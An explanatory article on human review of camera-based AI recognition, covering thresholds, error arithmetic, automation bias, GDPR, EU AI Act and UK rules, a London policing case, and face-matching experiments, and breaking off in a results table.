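# Human review in camera-based AI recognition: where people should decide, and how small systems arrange it

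## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a camera system?

Camera-based recognition uses software to find particular things in pictures, such as a known face, a number plate, a weapon or a fox. Police forces, shops, wildlife researchers and householders run such systems, some at a volume no team of people could match. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that live facial recognition scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024. The software makes mistakes, which can lead a police officer or a shop guard to stop the wrong person, so operators commonly have a person involved at some point before anyone acts on the result. This is usually called having a human in the loop, a phrase that covers several quite different jobs.

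### One image, from capture to audit

The decision path is the chain of steps an image goes through: capture, detection, score, threshold, alert, human check, action, and later appeal and audit. A street camera is a good example because British police and border documents describe the path for live facial recognition in some detail.

Suppose a woman walks past a police facial recognition camera. Software detects her face in a frame and converts its features into a numerical template. It compares that template with those of everyone on a watchlist, the stored set of faces that the police are looking for, and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score measures likeness on the software's own scale, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that two pictures show the same person. A weapon detector or a wildlife camera has no watchlist, but its model also scores each object it finds.

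The system then compares the woman's best score with a threshold, which is 0.6 in some British police systems, according to POST. If the score falls short, the software deletes her image and nobody sees it. If it clears the threshold, officers near the camera get an alert. The *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document*, the Home Office's policy for its immigration enforcement teams, calls the next step "adjudication". An engagement officer assesses the alert and decides whether to engage further with the person. The officer must weigh factors to do with the person, the software and the surroundings, such as poor light.

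People act only after that, and a correct match does not settle what they should do. In 2024–25, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,067 correct alerts and made 962 arrests from them.

Appeal and audit come later. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, covers both. It recommends an appeal route that affected people can easily use and regular sampling of decision logs, for example 10% of them, including both positive and negative outcomes. Negative outcomes are hard to sample from a street camera, because deleting the faces that did not match protects the privacy of passers-by but also leaves an auditor with no pictures to check for people the system missed.

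People make decisions well before the adjudication, when they choose the street, the hour and whose faces to look for. The *IE LFR SOP*, the Home Office's operating procedure for the same immigration teams, has separate sections on the authority to deploy, where and when to deploy, and who may go on a watchlist. Computer Weekly reports that the Metropolitan Police draws up a new watchlist less than 24 hours before each deployment and deletes it straight afterwards.

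People also choose the threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, plots how the rate of false matches changes with the threshold, so that whoever deploys an algorithm can pick a setting to suit the purpose. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2026) tested a live system made by Corsight partly to help police forces configure it. A shopkeeper who adds a face to a list or adjusts a sensitivity slider is making the same kind of decision, probably with less documentation. Unlike an adjudication, which decides a single image, these early choices affect every image that follows.

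### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" owe much to an argument about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much a person is involved in their use of force. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command. One with a human on the loop fires by itself, under an operator who can override it. One with a human out of the loop fires without any human input.

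Cameras can work in all three ways. The officer who must give approval before anyone makes an approach is in the loop. A car park attendant is on the loop if the barrier opens and shuts by itself while the attendant watches a screen and can step in. Nobody is in the loop when a garden sprinkler fires at anything its model classifies as a heron while the owner is at work.

Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that the operator made no practical difference. This matters beyond weapons, because giving someone the job of supervising a system does not by itself put them in the loop.

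Other lists include more terms. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, includes "after-the-loop", where people review what a system has done once it has finished. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* include "human-in-command", which usually means control over whether and when to use a system.

*Principles into Practice* also criticizes the many people who say "in the loop" without defining which loop they mean. This matters for the street camera because a human is in the loop for the decision to approach somebody, but not for the decision to ignore somebody. The software discards every face below the threshold, which is nearly all of them. The officer's check can therefore catch a false alert, where the model has matched someone to the wrong person, but even a good reviewer can't catch a miss, where a wanted person walks past without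 triggering an alert.

"Human in the loop" can also refer to people who train a system but don't review its output. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* includes people who give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. That is broad enough to include a volunteer who tags old photographs as "badger" or "deer" to train a model but decides nothing about live images. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* treats such labelling separately from the oversight of running systems. The distinction matters because labelling mistakes can affect how the model handles every later picture, while a reviewer's mistake affects one case. The same person may do both jobs if an operator uses the reviewer's verdicts in the next round of training.

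Human control over an automated system comes in degrees. Sheridan and Verplank's study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), sets out ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy. At the middle levels, the computer acts only with a person's approval, allows a limited time for a veto, or acts first and reports afterwards. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages that designers can automate to different extents: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The street camera automates the first two almost completely and leaves most of the rest to officers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation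 look like a loss of human control, and puts the two on separate axes. Cameras support this view to some extent, since the operator of software that scans every face unaided can still raise the threshold, remove a name from the list or switch the software off.

### Counting the errors

How much work reaches a reviewer, and how much of it is worth doing, depends on a few quantities. In an invented example, a shop compares the faces of 10,000 visitors with a list of people it has barred. Twenty of the visitors are on the list, so the base rate, the share of all images that contain what the system is meant to detect, is 0.2%. The owner tries three thresholds.

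| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Misses | Correctly ignored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 400 | 1 | 9,580 | 5% | 95% |
| Middle | 18 | 50 | 2 | 9,930 | 26% | 90% |
| High | 14 | 5 | 6 | 9,975 | 74% | 70% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 18 out of 68 at the middle setting. Recall is the share of real cases that produce an alert, which is 18 out of 20. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting gets rid of both kinds of error. The owner, not the software, has to decide whether 45 fewer false accusations justify four more barred visitors walking in unnoticed.

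Overall accuracy hides all of this. At the middle setting, the shop's system treats 9,948 of 10,000 visitors correctly, or 99.5%, yet nearly three in four alerts are wrong. A system that never raised an alert would score higher, at 99.8%. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can describe the accuracy of these algorithms. The standard practice is to plot the rate of matching the wrong person against the rate of failing to match the right one.

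Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the software. If 200 of the 10,000 visitors were on the list, the same camera at the middle threshold, with the same error rates, would give 180 correct alerts and 49 false ones, and precision would rise from 26% to 79%. A reviewer who used to reject most alerts would now confirm most of them. Test results from a supplier's trial where perhaps half the pictures contained a target may therefore be a poor guide to the alerts a buyer will see.

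The Metropolitan Police achieved high precision in 2024–25, when 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts (99.5%) were correct, according to POST. The briefing also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which is the ten false alerts divided by the millions of faces scanned rather than by the number of alerts.

Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past without an alert. It has to be measured in a trial where the testers know who is who. The National Physical Laboratory reported on such a trial in 2023, using data collected the year before. In response, the Metropolitan Police put the rate of correct matches at 89% with a threshold of 0.6 or above, in a statement that Sims reproduced in the trade magazine *Security Matters*. At that rate, the system would miss about one wanted face in nine, and probably more in a dense crowd or bad light.

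Moving the threshold can also change which groups the system misidentifies more often. MCTD, a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, welcomed the same trial's finding that false positives did not vary by race, age or gender to a statistically significant degree. That finding applies only to thresholds of 0.6 or above, so an operator who goes below 0.6 to catch more people can't rely on it.

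### One face or a whole list

Face recognition systems do either one-to-one matching or one-to-many search. One-to-one matching checks whether someone is who they claim to be, for example whether the person at the staff door is the person on the badge. One-to-many search compares a face with everybody on a list to find any match, which creates far more chances to be wrong.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the arithmetic. Call the chance that two different people's faces wrongly match in a single comparison FMR, the false match rate. The chance that one comparison does not go wrong is 1 − FMR. If the list holds N people, the chance that none of the N comparisons goes wrong is (1 − FMR)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

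1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is close to N × FMR when FMR is very small.

If the false match rate is one in a million and a shop has 500 faces on its list, each innocent visitor has a 0.05% chance of setting off a false alert, and 2,000 visitors a day produce about one. If the shop joins a scheme that shares 50,000 faces, the chance per visitor rises to nearly 5%, and the same 2,000 people set off almost 100 false alerts a day. Adding a name to a watchlist therefore raises the risk of a false alert for everyone who walks past the camera. Some groups get more false matches than others, because false match rates differ between demographic groups and because some groups have more faces on the list or more people passing the camera.

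The formula applies to search algorithms that make N separate comparisons. Most do, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not, and some of those adjust their scores so that the length of the list hardly matters. An operator can find out which kind it has only by testing searches on lists of realistic size.

The human role changes when the software searches a very long list of faces. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records. By the formula, a search with one false match per million comparisons is practically certain to produce at least one wrong match. NIST (2019) distinguishes "identification", a search with a threshold above zero, from "investigation", where the threshold is zero and the software returns its closest candidates however weak the likeness. An investigative search returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the database, so the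 person reading the list has to reject all the wrong ones. British police searches of recorded images also return a list of the most similar faces, and an operator verifies a match before passing it to investigators.

### What makes a check real

A person with a screen and an "approve" button counts as a human in the loop, even if that person never changes an outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that when such arrangements fail, the causes often lie outside the person's control. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The tendency to accept a machine's answer even against other evidence is called automation bias.

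Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), say an effective overseer needs four things: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The last two depend largely on the reviewer, though a bad employer can weaken them. The owner of a camera system has to supply evidence the reviewer can judge, time to judge it, and power to change the outcome.

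A reviewer needs evidence that would let them disagree with the software. Seeing the captured face next to the watchlist picture, both sharp enough to compare, lets them form their own view. The score then helps them judge how far to trust the software's match, but a message that reads only "match, 0.71" gives them nothing to examine.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows a person driving is quick, while judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. A shop guard who has to decide whether two faces match, and then whether the match justifies confronting a customer, must answer both kinds of question.

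A reviewer has power if their "no" stops the action and they aren't penalised for saying it. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. With cameras, the reviewer must also decide before anyone acts on the alert. A reviewer who opens it after a guard has stopped a customer can apologise and correct the record, but can't undo the stop.

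## Why keep a person in the decision, and what does the law require?

There are five common reasons for having a person check what a camera system finds. The person may know things that the picture doesn't show, and may notice when conditions have changed in ways the model can't handle. Someone has to be responsible for any action that follows, and the people it affects need someone they can dispute it with. Some people also believe that certain decisions require human judgement however good the software is. These reasons support different checks at different points in the decision process, so an operator who hasn't worked out which reason applies may well set up the wrong check.

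One London case is relevant to all of them. On 23 February 2024, a police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court wanted the brother for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on Thompson's later legal challenge, records that the officers doubted they had the right man. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after looking up his brother's police record and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone.

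### What a person can add to the picture

The software worked that day, at least in the narrow sense, because the brothers look alike and it measured a strong likeness. Information that was not in the image settled the matter. Small operators often have that sort of information too. A shopkeeper may know that the man in the alert has an identical twin, or that the manager lifted his ban last week. This is a reason to have someone with local knowledge or access to the right records check an alert before anyone acts on it. A contractor in another city who sees only two cropped faces can compare them, but has no more context than the software.

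If the machine is more accurate than the person, letting the person overrule it makes things worse. On accuracy alone, the case for a reviewer therefore gets weaker as precision rises. The Metropolitan Police had 2,067 correct alerts and 10 false ones in 2024–25. A reviewer who wrongly rejected just 1% of the correct alerts would discard about 21 real matches to catch at most 10 mistakes. The invented shop from the previous section, at its middle threshold, has 18 correct alerts and 50 false ones. A reviewer there who wrongly rejected 10% of the correct alerts would lose about two, but could prevent dozens of false accusations.

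Defenders reply that this sum treats the two errors as equally bad, even though a wrongful stop affects someone who has done nothing. They can also say that accuracy covers only whether two pictures show the same person, and that a similarity score has no bearing on whether to approach a man who is holding a toddler in a crowded street. This is a good argument for having a person decide whether to act. It is a weaker argument for having a person compare the faces, because whether that helps is an empirical question. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues, in *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough*, point out that researchers seldom test this for facial recognition, and that people bring their own biases.

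Bias is an awkward problem for defenders of human review. Relins and Birks (2026) note in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that testers can break down a purpose-built AI tool's error rate by ethnicity, gender or age. Doing the same for six shop guards is much harder, because each of them makes few decisions. Even if the software had no disparity, a guard who can only reject alerts would create one by giving white customers the benefit of the doubt on uncertain matches and black customers none. The defenders' best answer is to log every verdict and compare rejection rates across groups. A police force can do this, but a corner shop probably can't, because it has too few verdicts to compare.

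The argument about changed conditions, which is easy to confuse with the one about context, is that the model may be working on pictures unlike those its makers tested it on, because of fog, carnival face paint, or a camera that somebody has knocked sideways. A person may spot this at once, but a person who only reviews alerts often won't, since a fogged lens may simply produce fewer alerts, as a quiet afternoon would. This argument therefore supports having somebody watch the system as a whole. London's police have engagement officers assess the alerts, while a separate operator watches the live video to make sure that the system is working, with the faces of unmatched passers-by blurred. A senior officer, the Silver Commander, can suspend or end the deployment at any time.

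People who override an automatic system can also make mistakes. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. A journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left it alone. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the automatic system had information about the level of cooling water in a key tank, but the control room had no direct gauge for it. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them, so they overrode the system without information that it had.

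### Someone to answer for it

When a guard puts the wrong customer out of a shop, the customer and perhaps a court will want to know who made the decision. A person can be disciplined for it or called as a witness, unlike a similarity score. This is a reason to make a named person responsible for each action, with real authority over it, and to record that person's reasons.

Relins and Birks argue that purpose-built tools make such an arrangement workable. These tools produce a limited output, such as a match score, so people can state what the software contributed and who answers for acting on it. They think that general-purpose AI, built on large language models, blurs the division between the software's contribution and human responsibility, because it does part of the analysis itself and presents the result in persuasive prose. They write about policing in general, but the point also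 applies to cameras. If a product sends a guard the words "man behaving suspiciously near the exit", it has already drawn a conclusion, and it is much less clear what is left for the guard to decide.

Elish objects that the named person may take the blame without having control, and calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. After Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error, although managers had for some time ignored filters that kept clogging, and the control room was badly designed. Elish's more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and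 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A camera system could do the same. A guard might get a blurred picture, ten seconds and an "approve" button. After a wrongful accusation, the company could say that its staff always make the final decision, even though the guard didn't choose the threshold, the watchlist or the camera's position.

Defenders of human review can accept all of this and still want a person there. In a moral crumple zone the wrong person is held responsible, and removing the guard wouldn't correct that. They would rather divide responsibility according to control. The guard would answer for approving a match between two plainly different faces, the owner for the threshold and the staffing, and the supplier for error rates it did not disclose. London has something like this on paper, where one officer authorises each deployment, others command it, and engagement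 officers answer for what they do with an alert. Few shops have anything comparable, and without it Elish's objection stands, since the person nearest the customer is the easiest to blame.

### Someone to argue with

A person harmed by a match needs to reach someone who can change the outcome. That is a reason to offer an appeal to someone who can look at the images and hear the person's explanation, preferably not the original reviewer.

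Thompson could argue with the officers, and this helped up to a point, because they did not arrest him. But he still had to prove who he was, even though they already had doubts. Someone without a passport photograph on their phone would have had a harder time.

Appeals come late and help only people who know that a system flagged them. A shopper whom staff quietly follow around the aisles may never find out why. An appeal is therefore a poor substitute for a check before staff act. Appeals are still necessary when there is an earlier check, because a reviewer who looks at an alert on a screen decides without hearing from the person flagged.

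### Decisions that may call for a human

The last of the five arguments is that when somebody loses their liberty, or access to the only food shop nearby, another person should have considered their case. A person can listen to an explanation, show mercy, and make an exception that no rule provides for. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so better software doesn't weaken it. If it is right, somebody should make the decision afresh rather than just check the machine's answer.

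Many people would disagree. Someone whom the police wrongly detain may take little comfort from knowing that a person made the mistake, and might have preferred whichever process makes fewer of them. Human discretion also has a poor record, and it offers little protection when it rests on a hunch. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against British stop-and-search powers that let officers act on a "hunch" or "professional intuition", without reasonable suspicion.

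The argument for keeping a person in the decision is easier to defend when it separates fact from judgement. Whether two pictures show the same man is a question of fact, and it makes sense to leave it to whichever combination of people and software is right most often. Deciding what to do about him takes judgement. The argument is therefore strong when a match could lead to an arrest and very weak when the camera is identifying a fox.

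### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. It finds that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

Green's argument is roughly that when critics object to a system that makes worrying mistakes, the agency that wants to use it promises that an official will check every output. This promise weakens the criticism, although nobody has tested whether officials catch the mistakes. It also gives the agency and its supplier a false sense of security and a way to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

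Promises of this kind are common. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, calls it crucial that trained officers review every alert before any action. They may do this well, but having a review doesn't show how many errors it catches, and it may catch only some. According to the court papers, four of the 12 false alerts between January and October 2025 led to no contact. Officers presumably approached the wrong person in the other eight cases, though the force reports that none of the year's false alerts ended in an arrest.

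Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved it.

One reply is that Green's argument is a reason to test human checks, and that an imperfect reviewer may still be better than none. If a reviewer catches a third of the wrongful matches, removing the reviewer means more wrongful stops, unless the operator also gives up the system. But Green's point still holds where the system was approved because a reviewer was promised. The fair comparison is then with having no system, and the public still faces the two thirds of errors that the reviewer misses.

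Green's scheme is also meant for governments, and a shop can't put its cameras to a public vote. Its owner could still do a small version of the first stage by writing down what the system is for and testing whether staff reject the pairs that don't match in a set of picture pairs with known answers.

### Europe's data protection rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest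 the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, which includes facial data processed to identify someone.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It may apply if a gate automatically refuses entry to a barred customer. If the system instead alerts a guard, who decides whether to let the customer in, the article does not apply. An organisation can therefore avoid the rule by adding a person, an incentive that worries Green. Official guidance quoted by Green is meant to prevent this. It says that human involvement cannot be just a "token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

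In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a match score that guards nearly always follow, although the ruling did not concern cameras.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not settle how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. It is also unclear which actions by shops affect people significantly enough to count. Refusing someone entry to the only pharmacy in town probably does, and having a guard watch them for a few minutes probably doesn't, but many cases fall in between. A separate EU directive covers the police. The GDPR exempts purely household activity, but the Court of Justice has held that the exemption doesn't cover a home camera that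 also films the public street.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with human review more directly. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Most of these duties fall on the maker, but a different article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

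Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. The operator may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers a supermarket that compares shoppers' faces with a list of shoplifters, but not a staff door that checks whether a face matches a badge, or cameras that look only for number plates, weapons or animals.

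In the preamble, the lawmakers justified the rule by citing the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for people (*Recital 73*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The recital also makes the rule easier to meet. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. A shop with one guard on duty could therefore use a monitoring company for the other check.

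How much the second person adds depends on how separately the two reviewers judge. Suppose that each wrongly accepts 20% of false alerts and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of false alerts (0.2 × 0.2), but 19% of correct alerts will be rejected by at least one of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the second reviewer copies the first, the figures go back to 20% and 10%, and the shop gains nothing by paying the second reviewer. Real pairs will fall in between, since both can misread the same bad photograph.

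Article 14 does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer, and it sets no minimum time for the check, standard for the pictures, or test of competence. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft law for putting little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for, and the final text does little to address this. National agencies may fill in some of the detail. Spain's agency, AESIA, has published a guideline of more than 30 pages on the article.

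The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A shop might therefore need two people to confirm a match before it asks a customer to leave, while police in the same street need only one before they stop a suspect. The exception makes some sense, because a suspect may escape before a second officer can check the match. But it removes the extra check from settings where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, and Article 14 gives no criteria for what counts as disproportionate. Other parts of the Act prohibit police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on such a system's output.

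Article 14, including the two-person rule, does not apply yet. It is among the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were postponed by an amending law. The European Parliament approved that law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date for systems of this type is 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists biometrics among the areas the new date covers. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that are supposed to assess the systems.

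According to Orrick, a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Private systems have no such deadline, so a shop that keeps an old system unchanged may never need the second reviewer.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

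Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the gist of the European guidance into statute. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

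The Act also loosened the rule that contains the test. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by automated means if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. A car park that issues penalty charges from number plates alone can therefore probably rely on the looser rule, but a shop that uses facial recognition to bar people can't. The Act makes similar changes to the law on police data.

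Parliament did not define "meaningful" involvement. The Act sets no minimum review time, no requirement that the reviewer see both pictures, and no rate of disagreement below which the review starts to look like a formality. Ministers can make regulations about what does and doesn't count, but until they do, shop owners have to guess. A shop owner would probably struggle to show that a guard who has never rejected an alert was meaningfully involved.

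### The 2026 judgment on London's police

The High Court heard Thompson's case together with that of Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and ruled against both on 21 April 2026. The case was about whether officers had too much discretion.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, finding that its policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The Metropolitan Police rewrote its own policy in September 2024, but the claimants argued that the new version still gave officers too much discretion. Human rights law requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, which the judges, borrowing from an earlier case, described as decisions made on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

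Holgate and Farbey held that the new policy met this standard. Officers may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect certain events and infrastructure, or on specific intelligence about a wanted person. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or increases in crime. Separate rules cover who may go on the watchlist, and a senior officer must find each deployment proportionate.

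Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and an alert alone should not be enough for an arrest, a search or a detention. Yet the same passage sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to their assessment. An officer could reasonably conclude from this that they should normally approach the person.

The judges were not asked to decide whether this check works, and they did not. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges treated evidence about how officers apply it as irrelevant to the legal question. Thompson was stopped under the earlier policy, and he had already withdrawn that part of the claim on terms that included a payment to him. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out how much this narrow framing left unanswered. The judges wrote that they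 were concerned only with whether the policy was lawful, not with the merits of the technology. The Metropolitan Police nevertheless announced that the judgment confirms it is using the technology responsibly and with care, which goes beyond what the court decided.

British law favours keeping people out of one step, the handling of data on unmatched passers-by. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal called it crucial that the system deletes this data almost at once, before anyone can look at it.

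### New Zealand's code

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner took a different approach in the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which covers both businesses and public bodies that use software to recognise people by their faces or other physical features. The code came into force on 3 November 2025 and gave organisations already using such systems until August 2026 to comply. By then, the Commissioner had examined a supermarket trial in which staff confirmed each match before acting.

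The code first addresses whether the organisation should be using the system at all. The organisation must have a lawful purpose, the system must be effective for that purpose, and there must be no reasonable alternative with less risk to privacy. The benefits must also be proportionate to the intrusion. The organisation must then adopt whatever safeguards are reasonable in the circumstances. These can include human review, but the code does not specify who should do it or how, and it has no equivalent of the EU's two-person rule. What is reasonable could be quite different for a supermarket chain and a family-run corner shop.

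Of the laws described here, this one comes closest to the first half of Green's proposal, because the organisation must justify the system before relying on a person to check it. It leaves out the other half, since the organisation makes the assessment itself and needs no outside approval before turning on the cameras.

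## How often do human checkers catch the machine's mistakes?

Laws and policies that call for human review assume that a reviewer will catch at least some of a camera system's mistakes. Psychologists have tested this mostly with faces, by showing people two photographs and a computer's verdict on whether both show the same person. People catch some of the computer's errors, but they accept many others and reject some correct answers. When the software is good, the person and the software together usually score lower than the software alone.

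### Three experiments with 93% accurate software

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people to decide whether two cropped, greyscale photographs showed the same man. They preregistered their three experiments, publishing the plans before collecting any data. Participants received advice from Facenet, an openly available face recognition model that got 14 of about 200 pairs wrong (92.9% accuracy). It classified eight matches (two pictures of the same man) as mismatches, and six mismatches as matches. A false alert from a street camera is the second kind of error.

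In the first experiment, 94 people recruited at German universities each judged 192 pairs in four blocks. They had no help in one block, and in the other three they saw the software's answer with a note that listed its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The researchers had made these figures up and used the same software throughout.

The software's help raised scores slightly. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had a 92% chance of judging a typical pair correctly without help. The model's odds ratios imply a chance of about 94% with software described as 95% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and 93% with software described as 70% accurate. Actual averages were lower because hard pairs pulled them down. On average, the group never did better than the software alone.

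Participants did 19.3% better when the software's answer was right than when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they also did worse than their average without the software, probably because the answer misled them. Some of the drop may have occurred because the pairs that software gets wrong may also be harder for people.

The accuracy notes made little difference to scores. Scores were highest when the accuracy was unknown and lowest when the note gave 70%, but the differences between the three aided blocks were small enough to be due to chance. This is a reason to doubt that stating a system's accuracy makes users better at checking it, but it isn't good evidence for hiding the figure.

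In the block with unknown accuracy, 40 of the 94 participants beat the software, but so did 30 in the block without any help. The software made only three or four errors in each block of 48 pairs, so one or two lucky guesses could be enough to beat it.

Real checks rarely involve equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so Kokje and colleagues varied the proportion in their second experiment. Seventy-eight people judged three blocks of 40 pairs, always with the software's answer on screen. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a block, and nobody told the participants the proportion. It had no significant effect on the share of correct answers, but participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

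The share of correct answers is a poor measure here, as overall accuracy was for the invented shop. In the 5% block, only two of the 40 pairs were mismatches, so someone who always answered "match" would have scored 95%, above the software's 92.5%, without catching either mismatch. In that block, 29 people beat the software, compared with 13 in the evenly mixed block, and a habit of answering "match" may explain some of the difference. The software also classified only one mismatch as a match in each of the two blocks with rare mismatches, so the experiment can't show how often people catch a rare false match.

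Earlier studies disagree about whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that they did, in an experiment where participants learned whether their decisions were right. Two other studies, like Kokje's, gave no such feedback and found no effect on accuracy. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) told participants that 10% of pairs were mismatches and found them biased towards "match", especially when the software gave only a plain verdict. About one in 200 of the London police's alerts was false in 2024–25, a far smaller share than in any of these tests.

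The third experiment tested whether more information would help. Seventy-five people judged 160 pairs, half of them with a similarity percentage beside the software's verdict. Scores were 1.13% higher with the percentage, but the whole gain came from pairs that the software had judged correctly. Participants did 29.2% worse when the software was wrong than when it was right. Seeing the percentage also made them more certain of their decisions.

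This is a little surprising, because most of the software's wrong answers had scores close to its cut-off. Participants could have taken a middling percentage as a warning, but apparently few did. Mueller's participants had seen the score without a verdict, and their answers were less biased. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score makes people think harder when it appears alone, but makes them more confident in the verdict when it appears with one, as when a guard's screen reads "match, 71%".

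### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Kokje's experiments built on work by Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Online participants in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with the software's answer on screen. A control group had no help in either half and did not improve. The answers came from a real system that had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers planted errors, usually on the pairs closest to its threshold. They ran five experiments, with these average scores for the groups that had help:

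| Software's accuracy | What participants saw or knew | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Verdict only, accuracy known | 75% | 83% |
| 98% | Verdict and similarity score, accuracy known | 76% | 87% |
| 93% | Verdict only, accuracy known | 77% | 84% |
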